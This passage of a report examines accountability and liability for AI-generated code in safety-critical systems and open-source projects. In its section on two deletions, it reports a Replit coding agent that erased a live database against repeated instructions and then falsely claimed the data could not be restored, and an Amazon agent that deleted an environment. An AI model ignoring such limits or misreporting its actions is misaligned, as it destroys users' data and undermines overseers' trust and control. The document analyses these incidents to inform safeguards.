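| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

An assistant whose code went unchecked into a level A system would therefore need TQL-1. It is hard to see how a current language model could qualify, since someone would have to specify what it should produce for any request and then show that it does. A team can freeze the model's version and settings so that the same request gives the same code, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that repeatability is not validation. The code could be wrong in the same way every time. In practice, teams therefore have to rely on verifying the assistant's output.

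The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, takes much the same view of AI tools. It told a conference of aviation authorities in September that tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs (EASA, 2026). If people rely on an output for safety without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

ISO 26262 reaches a similar result by combining two ratings into a tool confidence level (TCL), as Analog Devices explains on its engineering site. Tool impact is TI1 if the team can argue that a tool malfunction could not affect safety, and TI2 otherwise. An assistant that writes braking code is TI2. Tool error detection is TD1 if the team has high confidence that it would prevent or catch a wrong output, TD2 for medium confidence, and TD3 otherwise. TI1 always leads to TCL1, which requires no qualification. With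 TI2, detection ratings of TD1, TD2 and TD3 lead to TCL1, TCL2 and TCL3 respectively.

A team can qualify a tool by trying it on examples with known answers, as researchers did with a proof tool in *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021). Claiming TD1 and skipping qualification takes less work. Some chip designers believe every tool must be TCL1, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Understanding How To Assess Tool Confidence Levels For ISO 26262*, although the aim is to classify each tool accurately for its use.

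### A braking function, checked twice

Suppose a supplier needs an ASIL D function that turns brake pedal position into brake pressure. The pedal has two sensors in case one fails. If their readings differ by more than five percentage points, the function must use the higher one and switch on a warning light. An assistant drafts the function and gets the warning right, but averages the two readings. While both sensors work, hardly anyone would notice the error. If one sticks at zero and the driver presses the pedal to 80%, the car brakes as if she had pressed it to 40%.

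In the first version, an engineer who has not seen the code writes tests from the requirement. One test uses readings of 0% and 80%, with an expected result of 80%. The function returns 40%, the test fails, and somebody corrects the code. A second engineer then compares the function with the requirement line by line. The team has good reason to expect these checks to catch wrong output from the assistant, so it claims TD1. This makes the assistant TCL1, which means it needs no qualification.

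In the second version, the project is late and the assistant also writes the tests. Its own code is already in its context, so the test checks for 40%, much as the generated test for the shop treated a blank as "sold out". The reviewer has thirty functions to approve before lunch. He sees that the tests pass, reads a clear summary and signs.

| Entry in the safety file | Full independent verification | Generated tests, hurried review |
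|---|---|---|
| Code and tests linked to the requirement | Yes | Yes |
| All tests passed | Yes, after a correction | Yes, with 40% as the expected result |
| Full MC/DC coverage | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer's signature | Yes, after a close comparison | Yes, after a skim |
| Tool error detection | TD1, and true | TD1, and false |

The file can look the same in both versions, even though over-trust has made the claim of high error detection false. An accurate rating might be TD3, which would make the assistant TCL3 and require qualification. The example is invented, and this conclusion is an inference from how the classification works.

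A conscientious safety manager could notice part of the problem. Teams assess a tool separately for each use, and writing tests is a second use that can fail in its own ways. A real car would also go through further tests, perhaps one with a sensor disconnected. The hurried review is harder to detect, because the record contains a signature whether or not the reviewer was careful. According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a record of human acceptance does not establish that the work is correct. It cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it.

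When an AI assistant generates a function, it is possible that nobody has looked at the requirement, whereas an engineer writing the function by hand must at least look at it to know what to write. Even so, reviewers signed things they had barely read long before AI, and engineers can misread a requirement and then test for their own misreading.

### Whether a second agent counts as independent

An obvious remedy is to have another agent check the code. Sion and April tested this with three small web services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote each service five times from a specification, along with its own tests. All 15 programs were correct. To find out which tests would detect a mistake, the researchers used 46 versions, each with a deliberate fault.

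The builder's tests detected 85.1% of the faults on average, while tests by the same model in a fresh conversation detected 95.4%. This fresh verifier wrote one set of tests from the specification alone, then added more once it could read the code. It did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one and the same on 34 (p = 0.006). The builder had handled some subtle cases correctly but never tested them, so a later change could have broken them without anyone noticing.

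GPT-5.5, a verifier from a different company, detected 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests. This is a little surprising, since two different models should share fewer blind spots than one model used twice. But Sion and April compared only one such pair, and GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task. They cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson in which even programs that people had developed independently failed in correlated ways.

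The fresh verifier also raised open questions about the specification, but its tests would have blocked a correct program in 14 of the 15 runs. Most of these false alarms came from a defect in the researchers' own test software, and eight remained after they fixed it.

For the braking function, a fresh session given only the requirement would probably produce 80% as the expected value, so it would be an easy check to add to the second version of the story. It could not replace the engineer without further argument, because the team would then be relying on one unqualified tool to check another. The three services also had no sensors, hardware or strict time limits.

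### Generated code and the MISRA rules

Many teams that write safety-critical software in C or C++ follow the MISRA guidelines, which restrict the languages to their more predictable parts. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), Malik Muhammad Umer checked code from several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, against the MISRA C++ rules. None of them produced compliant code by default, according to a summary by Zinovyeva and colleagues. Newer models may do better.

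Zinovyeva and colleagues, who work at Amazon Web Services and AUMOVIO, compared generated functions with production code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written earlier. They counted violations of rules inspired by MISRA and by AUTOSAR, another set of automotive standards. For 574 functions in C, the engineers' code averaged 2.45 violations per function, and every model averaged fewer. The lowest average was 1.22, from the open model Qwen3-32B with the rules in its prompt.

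The researchers warn against concluding that the generated code was safer. Their checker looks for patterns in the text, and a typical rule requires a function to check a pointer (the address of some data) before using it. The models add that check everywhere. Engineers often leave it out because another part of the program already guarantees that the pointer is valid, which the checker cannot detect. The extra checks also take up memory and make it harder to work out how long the code will take to run. For the 248 C++ functions, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, the engineers had the fewest violations, 0.84 compared with 1.25 for the best model.

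Nobody tested whether the generated functions worked. A braking function that averages its sensor readings could pass all these rules, so passing a rule checker is weak support for claiming TD1.

Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant on real projects for two weeks. It had separate commands for generating, editing and verifying code, so developers could run the check themselves instead of relying on the agent. Zinovyeva and colleagues stress that verification was the most used command, but it got four mentions and the other two got three each. More interestingly, developers also ran the verification command on code they had written themselves. Only one of the nine said generated code always conformed to the rules.

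Four of the nine used the assistant daily and four rarely. In *Culture Clashes*, Thomas and Wagner (2026) warn about both over-reliance on language models in safety-critical engineering and unwarranted rejection of them. If a tool would have found faults that people miss, rejecting it leaves those faults undetected.

In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had language models write an adaptive cruise control system, checked the code with static analysis, tests and simulation, and fed the results back to the models. Coding agents now work in a similar way. Fakih and colleagues, whom Zinovyeva and colleagues cite, raised the success rate of generated code for industrial controllers from 47% to 72% by combining extra training with repeated verification.

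### How far it has spread

Generated code is already in products that can hurt people. A 2025 survey of over 750 people for Black Duck, a software security company, found that 89% of teams working on embedded software (the software inside devices) used AI coding assistants. A quarter of the organisations prohibited them, and 75% of those (about 19% of all organisations surveyed) admitted that developers used them anyway.

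RunSafe Security, another vendor, surveyed more than 200 people in the United States, Britain and Germany who work on embedded systems in critical infrastructure, as Cox (2025) reports in *New RunSafe Security Report*. Of these, 80.5% said they currently used AI tools and 83.5% said they had put generated code into production, according to Design & Development Today's *Report Details AI and Security Gaps for Embedded Software*. The second figure is unexpectedly higher, perhaps because some people had stopped using AI or counted code from colleagues and suppliers. Help Net Security's *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software development* lists medical equipment, vehicles, power grids and industrial plants among the places where such code runs.

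Both companies sell products that address the risks they describe. Their figures also don't show how critical the code is. A hospital pump, for example, contains software that controls the dose and software that dims the screen. *The close future of software engineering*, an interview study of senior engineers at four companies, found 14 challenges in adopting generative AI. It starts from the premise that embedded systems need predictability and traceability, and that generated work can undermine both.

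It would be hard to establish whether generated code has already caused an injury or a recall. A recall notice typically describes the software fault and the affected products. It need not mention whether an assistant wrote the faulty line, and the manufacturer may not know. The version history records who submitted the code, but a developer who accepts suggestions all day may not remember which lines she wrote herself, and one who used an assistant against company policy has a reason not to disclose it.

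A lack of recorded cases would therefore be weak evidence that generated code is safe, and no evidence of hidden injuries. Zinovyeva and colleagues recommend keeping a log of prompts, context, model versions and analysis reports. Investigators could then at least find out where a fault came from.

### What regulators have covered so far

Most official work on AI and safety concerns AI inside the product, such as a neural network that recognises a runway, which is a different problem from generated code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) quotes a document on machine learning in aviation that describes the link between requirements and implementation in such systems as "statistical rather than deterministic". A trained network has no line of code that a reviewer could trace to a requirement. Generated code is ordinary code, and the existing methods apply to it if people carry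 them out.

According to Unmanned Airspace, the rules on trustworthy AI that EASA proposed in November 2025 cover machine learning, and generative AI will follow later. Workshop slides from ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-related systems, list a separate aviation standard for AI, ED-324, as due at the end of 2026.

The FAA does not appear to have issued guidance on AI-written code in aircraft. Its *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) was an interim policy for its own employees and contractors. According to AIN (2025), the policy barred them from citing generative AI as direct evidence for a decision. The FAA roadmap for AI safety also recommends treating AI as a tool and assigning responsibility clearly to people. Accepting an AI reviewer's signature would fit poorly with that recommendation.

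In medicine, the FDA began a consultation in August 2026 on devices that contain generative AI. According to MedTech Dive, no device on the market uses it in a regulated way yet. The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is more relevant to tools, but it covers software that manufacturers use in production and quality management. Craven (2025) reports in *FDA finalizes device production and quality system software guidance* that the agency left some concerns about validating certain tools unaddressed when it finalised an earlier version. Consultants already publish advice such as Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026).

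The draft ISO/IEC TS 22440 may address AI coding assistants most directly. Its scope includes using AI "to design, develop and verify safety-related functions", according to the British standards body BSI, and it has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to ELISA's slides. Until it is published, teams have to use their own judgement in applying rules for conventional tools to assistants.

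### What a proof can settle

Formal proof could remove much of the need to trust the assistant or a tired reviewer. An engineer states in mathematical terms what the program must do, and a computer checks that the code does it for every possible input. Testing every input individually quickly becomes harder as the problem grows. If a pedal has two sensors that can each report 4,096 values, there are about 16.8 million pairs of readings, which a computer could still try one by one. If the result also depends on the previous pair, there are about 281 trillion combinations.

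Suppose the engineer specifies that the function must return the higher of the two readings whenever they differ by more than five points. A version that returns the average cannot be proved to meet that specification, so the check fails regardless of who wrote the code or how late the project is. But the specification has to come from the requirement, because if the assistant derives it from its own code, the proof will only confirm that the function returns the average.

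The FAA already recognises a supplement to DO-178C on formal methods. Proof also lets a team trust the proof tool instead of the assistant. An assistant that writes unchecked level A code would need TQL-1, whereas a proof tool that justifies leaving out some tests needs only TQL-4. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software* promotes a product that combines AI with proofs in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal verification. Its argument is sound, although the company has an obvious interest in making it.

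Most industrial code is written in languages less suited to proof. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding*, built a system that has a language model write Java, checks the code through formal models and sends it back for improvement if necessary. They describe the resulting evidence as "a step toward certification". The developer never has to read the formal models, so people without mathematical training can use the method. However, somebody still has to confirm that the models express what the developer meant.

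Sion and April use a distinction from earlier work by Zave and Jackson that shows what a proof leaves open. A correct development needs two things:

P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R

The program P must satisfy the specification S. Together with the assumptions W about the world, S must also guarantee R, which is what people need. A proof of the code establishes only that P satisfies S.

The braking requirement has this kind of flaw. Using the higher reading is safe if a broken sensor reads too low, but a sensor can also stick at 100%. A function that provably meets the specification would then brake at full force on a motorway with the driver's foot off the pedal. New tests, full coverage and a careful comparison with the requirement would all miss this, because they all rely on the requirement being correct. Finding the flaw takes someone who knows how pedal sensors fail, perhaps from reading the manufacturer's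 data sheet.

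## Who answers for generated code inside teams and open-source projects

Most software falls outside the safety standards, so companies and open-source projects decide for themselves who has to explain a change and answer for it when it fails. This duty, called accountability, is separate from the legal duty to pay for harm, so a developer may have to answer to her colleagues for a fault that cost nobody any money.

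### From the author to the manager

A code change usually involves several people. The author writes it and explains why the project needs it. A reviewer reads it, and an approver, often the same person, decides whether to merge it. An operator keeps the system running and deals with failures. A manager sets the deadlines and chooses the tools. Each of them can ask the author about the change, because the author had to understand it at least well enough to write it.

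The author of generated code may not have understood it even that well. Suppose the shop discovers in March that it has shown some products as sold out since November because the assistant's code treated blanks in the supplier's data as zeros. The operator asks the author, but she delegated the feature to the assistant and never saw the line. The reviewer was the first person to read it, and he assumed she had chosen zero for a reason. The approver trusted the reviewer, and the manager had wanted the feature before Christmas. None of them can explain why the code treats a blank as zero, even though they can all honestly describe what they did.

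An author who wrote the line herself might have made the same mistake, but she could probably explain that she took a blank to mean "none left". Her colleagues would then look for the same assumption in her other features. If an author can't explain the line, her colleagues have to investigate the code as if a stranger had written it, which is one practical consequence of cognitive debt.

### Sign-off and disclosure in the Linux kernel

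The Linux kernel project already had a form of personal accountability before AI. Every patch (a proposed change) carries a Signed-off-by line, in which a person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they have the right to contribute the code. At a 2025 summit, the kernel's maintainers agreed that a human must be accountable for patches and that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

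*AI Coding Assistants*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line. The person submitting the patch must review all the generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence, sign off personally and take full responsibility. Someone who uses an assistant to find a bug should normally also have it reproduce the bug and write a fix, but only a person may send the result to the maintainers.

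The first version of these rules also told contributors to add an Assisted-by tag naming the tool and the model. Corbet (2026), in the mailing-list thread *coding-assistants*, recalled that the tag was meant to let maintainers find patches written with a particular model if a court ruling on copyright went against it or if it proved prone to certain security faults. Corbet could not say whether either use would matter. In July 2026, Brauner (2026) argued in the same thread that the model names were free advertising for software companies and added little information, and the tag became "Assisted-by: LLM". In October, the maintainers decided at a summit in Prague to drop the tag, as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports.

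The tag failed mainly because nobody could enforce it. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10% of 18,533 recent kernel changes carried it, although developers apparently used AI much more widely. Many contributors had never heard of the requirement, others deliberately ignored it, and at least one maintainer removed the tags before applying patches. According to *coding-assistants*, one participant in the July discussion pointed out that a contributor can deny having used AI and that there is no definite proof.

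The maintainers still want contributors to explain how they produced a patch, but in the cover letter (the email that introduces a set of patches) rather than in the project's permanent history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, objects that it will be hard to tell whether generated code caused serious defects. Investigators will indeed have to search old emails, but they could learn very little from a missing tag when only a tenth of the changes carried one.

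A script can detect a missing sign-off, but not whether the person who signed read the code. A reviewer's signature in a safety file has the same weakness. The Linux kernel relies on its reviewers to notice, and they have limited time. Lorenzo Stoakes, a lead reviewer, stepped back from memory management in November 2026 because poor AI patches were wasting too much of his time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. But Linus Torvalds, the kernel's creator, credited AI patches with much of the improvement in the latest version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

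### Human involvement, bans and bug reports

LLVM, a project that provides building blocks for compilers, received more and more nuisance contributions written with AI during 2025, according to its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The policy it then adopted lets contributors use any tool, but they must read and review everything a model generates before they ask anyone else to, and they should be able to answer questions about it. They must also label contributions that contain a substantial amount of generated content, but only to help reviewers. Unlike the kernel's maintainers, LLVM never meant to track which parts of its code were generated.

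LLVM bans agents that post or act in the project's online spaces without human approval. It also forbids using AI on "good first issues", easy problems set aside for newcomers to learn the code. Few other rules protect learning so directly. A newcomer could still break this rule without anyone noticing, but they would mostly harm their own learning.

A reviewer can partly check whether a contributor understands a change by asking about it, although the contributor can paste the questions into a chatbot. LLVM's maintainers don't need to prove that this happened. They can label a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than it is worth, ask the author to make it smaller or more useful, and eventually have the discussion locked. They can judge a patch's usefulness, but not its origin, from the patch itself. LLVM's policy states that nobody can weigh usefulness objectively,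 so a contributor has to accept the maintainers' judgement.

Some projects forbid AI contributions. The council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, did so in April 2024, citing copyright, quality and ethical concerns. In 2025, QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, adopted a policy of declining generated code because it was unclear how a contributor could truthfully certify the Developer Certificate of Origin for it. Kant (2025), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, a comment on LLVM's draft, called QEMU's policy "much stricter" but noted that it allows exceptions.

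A ban on generated code is as hard to enforce as a disclosure tag, since maintainers can only act when AI use is obvious or admitted. Honest contributors will comply or stay away, while others can submit generated code without saying so. But a ban lets maintainers reject an obviously generated patch without explaining everything wrong with it.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were receiving AI-written reports of security flaws that didn't exist, and someone had to investigate each plausible one. In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer, began requiring people who reported flaws to disclose any use of AI, and banning those who sent worthless reports. In January 2026 the project stopped paying for reports of security flaws. This removed a reason to send in guesses without anyone having to prove who had used AI. It also ended payments to careful researchers,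 some of whom use AI well. A few months earlier, Stenberg had praised a set of AI-assisted findings that led to dozens of fixes.

| Project | What contributors must do | What maintainers can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Review the code, sign off personally and take full responsibility | The presence of a sign-off, but not the reading behind it |
| LLVM | Read everything first, label generated content and answer questions | Answers during review, and the closing of contributions that cost too much to review |
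| Gentoo | Make contributions without AI | Rejection of obvious or admitted cases |
| curl (security reports) | Disclose AI use and report only real flaws | Bans for worthless reports, and no payment for any report |

Bans on AI-assisted contributions seem to be the exception. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in only 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure.

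### Who pays for the review

*Who Pays the Review Cost?*, published in October 2026, asks who does the work of checking that generated code is fit to merge. The team's first paper, based on a survey of the same size, reported that reviewers were stricter with pull requests by AI than with those by people. In the second survey, 78% of respondents had reviewed at least ten pull requests that they regarded as mainly AI-written.

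Since such pull requests became common, 78% of respondents had seen an increase in the number that needed review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. Twenty-six percent considered low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem. One respondent called the arrangement unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". In that case the team loses 50 minutes, but any measure of the author's code output will improve.

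Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work an author leaves to the reviewer by submitting a change without a clear purpose, evidence that it works or someone to maintain it. Even if the change is correct, the reviewer has to find out what it is for and test the cases the author did not.

The conditions reviewers set mostly return this work to the author. Before they start on an AI pull request, 67% want the automated tests to pass, 57% want a clear description and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. A vague, generic description was the most common reason for postponing or skipping a review (65%), ahead of very large changes and missing tests (51% each). Only 19% said they applied the same criteria to everyone's work.

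The respondents also rated how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation if it had passed the automated tests. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52% were likely to accept a person's work and 20% an AI's. For security-sensitive code, where reviewers wanted an explanation from everybody, the figures were 8% and 5%. The questions about AI always came second and differed slightly in wording, so the researchers treat these gaps as upper limits. But even a smaller gap would give contributors a reason to leave out a tag disclosing AI use, such as the kernel's.

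The survey asked reviewers whether the burden falls on reviewers. Nobody timed the work or asked contributors how long they had spent preparing it. Two studies that Rahman and colleagues summarise looked at actual reviews. Zhong and colleagues examined 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. That is extra work, but the difference is much smaller than ten minutes against an hour. Duma and colleagues found that many AI pull requests received no review at all. Some may have been trivial, but for the rest, the burden falls on whoever uses the software later.

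Newcomers may bear part of this burden too. If they suspected a newcomer of submitting AI output and moving on, 56% of respondents would ask for proof of understanding before reviewing the change. Respondents gave little weight to an active GitHub profile and much more to evidence of testing and a professional response to feedback, both of which a newcomer can provide without a reputation. These criteria are fair to people who do the work, but some reviewers said they now wrote fewer explanations meant to teach. In another study cited in the paper, the share of one-time contributors' changes that projects merged fell about 18% below an estimate of what it would have been otherwise.

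Respondents' proposed remedies include limiting how many AI pull requests one person can have open and requiring evidence that fits the risk, such as a plan for undoing a database change. In their other paper, Rahman and colleagues recommend experiments on whether ownership statements and human-checked tests influence approval. Until someone runs them, it is unclear whether ownership statements would improve the code or just become another formality.

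Teams can also have AI do some of the reviewing. One participant in *What Should I Do?* (2026), a study of guidelines for using AI in software engineering, has other models review each pull request before the team sees it. The study raises doubts about whether people can review AI contributions at their current scale.

### Two deletions and a patch

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without his permission, but according to his public posts at the time, it ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records of more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

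The agent could delete the data because it had access to the live database, and the ban on changes existed only as text in the conversation. A language model may ignore such text, but a database set to refuse the command will block it whatever the model does. Lemkin blamed the product. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and called the deletion unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, make it easier to restore data, and add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it make changes.

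When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent generated a confession to having panicked. A model can generate a plausible account of its behavior whether or not the account is true, so the confession did not amount to accountability. Masad's answer was more useful because he could change the product.

In the second case, the cause is disputed. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had contributed to a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) the previous December. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. The agent had the same permissions as the engineers, and its changes did not need a second approval.

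Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. It also stressed that the outage affected only one service, a tool for tracking spending, in one region. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

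These accounts are largely compatible. An engineer with excessive permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but would probably have hesitated first. Amazon's remedy also suggests that the missing check was a fault in its process as well as one person's mistake, since somebody had designed the process to require only one approval.

The third case, from October 2026, caused no harm. Torvalds used Anthropic's agent Claude Code to work on an old kernel problem that slows computers when many processors read the same file. According to Slashdot, which quotes several other outlets, the agent wrote the code, the tests and the first documentation under his direction, and he ran the speed measurements himself. In one artificial test, the new code ran 23 times as fast as the old code.

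Torvalds has the final say over what goes into the kernel, but he still posted the patches for review. Reviewers found a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen in a certain order, and raised concerns about how the code frees memory. Nobody had to argue about who was at fault, and Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same problem before.

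| Case | What the agent could do | What was missing | Who took the blame | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Change the live database | A technical barrier behind the instruction to change nothing | Replit, whose chief executive apologised | Separate databases, easier recovery, a planning mode |
| AWS, December 2025 | Use an engineer's broad permissions | A second approval | The user, according to Amazon | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems |
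| Linux kernel, October 2026 | Write patches, but not merge them | Nothing, since review caught the fault in time | Nobody | Another developer took over |

### Owning the code or absorbing the blame

Many experienced developers think whoever submits code is responsible for it, whatever tool they used. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes Armin Ronacher, creator of the web framework Flask, as saying "I still treat every line as my responsibility". It also reports that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calls it a dereliction of duty to deliver code without proof that it works. He complains of junior engineers who leave huge, untested pull requests for their colleagues to sort out.

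There are good reasons to hold the author of a change responsible for generated code. A model cannot lose its colleagues' trust or attend a meeting to discuss the change. The author also usually knows what the change is for, so she can check it with less effort than a reviewer who has to work that out first. If she doesn't have to answer for it, she can save time by leaving the checking to other people. Torvalds takes a similar position, rejecting rules against particular tools and expecting kernel developers to understand what they are doing.

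The opposing view draws on Madeleine Clare Elish's concept of a "moral crumple zone", which she describes in a 2019 paper as a person taking the blame for the failure of an automated system that they had little control over. The term refers to the crumple zone that protects a car's driver in a crash, but here the system and the organisation behind it are protected at the expense of the nearest human. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which public attention focused far more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had shaped those errors.

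A developer can end up in the same position. Suppose her employer tells her to use an agent and expects 30 changes a day. If reading one change carefully takes 20 minutes, reading them all would take ten hours. She will skim most of them and sign all of them, and when one fails, she will be on record as having approved it. The rule that she owns her code would be formally correct, but her employer made it impossible to follow. *Architectures of Error* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that holding the AI itself responsible is too simple, and that teams which combine generated and human-written code need clearly defined roles and explicit accountability. The paper does not discuss quotas.

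The Replit case fits neither view neatly. Lemkin chose the tool and gave it the work, so he was answerable for the loss on a strict reading of the ownership rule. But he had no way to enforce his own instruction, and holding him more strictly responsible would not have separated the two databases. He did not become a crumple zone either, because the company accepted the blame. His large audience may have helped. An unknown employee who lost the same data might have had a much harder time explaining it to her manager.

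Amazon's reply comes closer to what Elish describes, because the company blamed user error and cleared the tool, which it also sells. According to the Financial Times, Amazon had also set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. But it did not publicly name the engineer, and it changed its process instead of just telling people to be more careful. There is no public record of whether anyone was disciplined, so the case is at most a partial example. It also doesn't refute the ownership rule, because an engineer who lets an agent work on a live system should know what the agent is allowed to delete.

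The kernel patch shows personal ownership under the best conditions, since Torvalds chose the tool himself, had no manager setting a quota, and knew the code as well as almost anyone. He still missed the race condition, or at least posted the patches before he had found it. Independent review found the fault, and ownership made it clear who would deal with it. A project that asks authors to take full responsibility but lets its reviewers burn out would lose the kind of review that caught this fault.

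The ownership rule is therefore fairest to people who could have acted differently. A volunteer who sends a patch to LLVM chose the tool, the size of the change and when to submit it, and nobody would have minded if they had waited. An employee may have chosen none of these. It is reasonable to hold her responsible for her code if she has time to read it, can refuse to submit it, and can repair any damage the agent could do. A manager who sets a quota that rules out careful reading should answer for the skimming, and whoever grants an agent access to live data should answer for that access.

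In the shop, the author should still have to explain why she never asked what a blank meant. The manager who wanted the feature before Christmas should have to say what work he expected her to skip.

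## Legal liability when generated code causes harm

Liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, depends on what the injured person can prove and against whom. When a coding assistant generated the code, the company that provides the assistant is another possible defendant.

### A pump and four defendants

Suppose a patient's home pump gives him 2 mg of a strong painkiller an hour. The pump maker bought the dosing software from a small software company, where a developer had a coding agent write the part that reads the drug's concentration from a chip in each cartridge. The chip reader's documentation warns that the first reading after a cartridge change may still come from the old cartridge, so programs must discard it. Neither the developer nor the agent opened that page. The agent's tests used a simulated reader that always returned the correct concentration, and the developer and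 a reviewer at the pump maker approved the code after skimming it.

The patient's old cartridges contained 1 mg per millilitre, so the pump ran at 2 ml an hour. He then inserts one containing 5 mg per millilitre. The pump uses the old reading, keeps running at 2 ml an hour and gives him 10 mg an hour, five times the prescribed dose. He survives with brain damage, and his care and lost earnings come to €2 million.

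An injured person can claim in two main ways. In negligence, he must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused his injury. In product liability, he must prove that a defective product caused it, and under strict liability it doesn't matter how careful the maker was. Roger Traynor, a California judge, made the classic American argument for strict liability in a lawsuit against a Coca-Cola bottler. As SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts, he argued that manufacturers can guard against hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against the rest as a cost of doing business.

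| Defendant | What the patient must prove in negligence | What he must prove in product liability | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | She was careless, and care would have prevented the overdose | Usually no claim, since her employer is the maker | She is unlikely to have €2 million |
| Software company | Its employee or its own procedures were careless | Its software was defective and caused the injury | American courts disagree on whether software is a product |
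| Pump maker | Its review or testing was careless | The pump was defective and caused the injury | US federal law protects some approved devices |
| AI supplier | It was careless in making or selling the assistant | The assistant itself was defective and caused the injury | Two other companies were supposed to check the code |

### Whether skipping the documentation was careless

California law makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Other American states have similar rules. One well-known way to decide what counts as ordinary care comes from the judge Learned Hand, who suggested in 1947 that a person is careless if

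B < P × L

Under the formula, skipping a precaution is careless if its cost (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) multiplied by the size of that harm (L). Suppose that reading the chip reader's documentation costs €25 of the developer's time and has a one in a thousand chance of preventing a €2 million injury. P × L is €2,000, far more than €25, so skipping the documentation was careless. For a shop's stock display, the same reading might have a one in twenty chance of preventing a €200 loss. P × L is then only €10, so skipping it would be reasonable. Courts rarely have figures like these, and many don't use the formula, but they generally expect more care where the possible harm is greater.

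A developer who left the documentation to an agent would not necessarily be excused because most developers now do the same. Following common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but a whole industry's practice can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though such radios were not yet standard equipment.

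These principles are settled in American law, but how they apply to a developer who delegates code to an agent is still debated. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* concludes that courts have not yet adopted a general duty for generative AI, and that causation and proof remain central.

A claim based only on the developer's failure to read the documentation could fail on causation. If the documentation did not mention old readings, reading it would not have prevented the overdose, however careless it was to skip it. The developer's lawyer could also argue that reading is only one way of taking care. Someone who changed a cartridge on a real pump and measured the flow would have found the fault without reading the documentation.

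But nobody in this case did that either. The patient's lawyer would do better to challenge the whole process, in which the agent tested its own assumption and two people approved the code without checking it. If the pump maker had told regulators that it followed IEC 62304, the software standard for medical devices, the fact that reviewers signed off after only skimming the code would be useful evidence against the company. Courts often treat a breach of an industry standard as a sign of carelessness, though not as proof.

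Some harm may occur even when everyone takes reasonable care, and then nobody is negligent. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is still an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents. The pump does not raise that problem, because a routine test would have exposed the fault.

Even if the patient could prove that the developer was careless, he would probably sue her employer. Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees carelessly cause at work, and they are more likely to be insured. A self-employed developer has no employer to pay in her place. Januschewsky (2026) is an Austrian who builds his own tools with Claude Code and is about to release an app to other users. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, he argues that the new European product liability rules matter more to small businesses that build software than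 the EU's AI Act does.

### Software as a product in Europe

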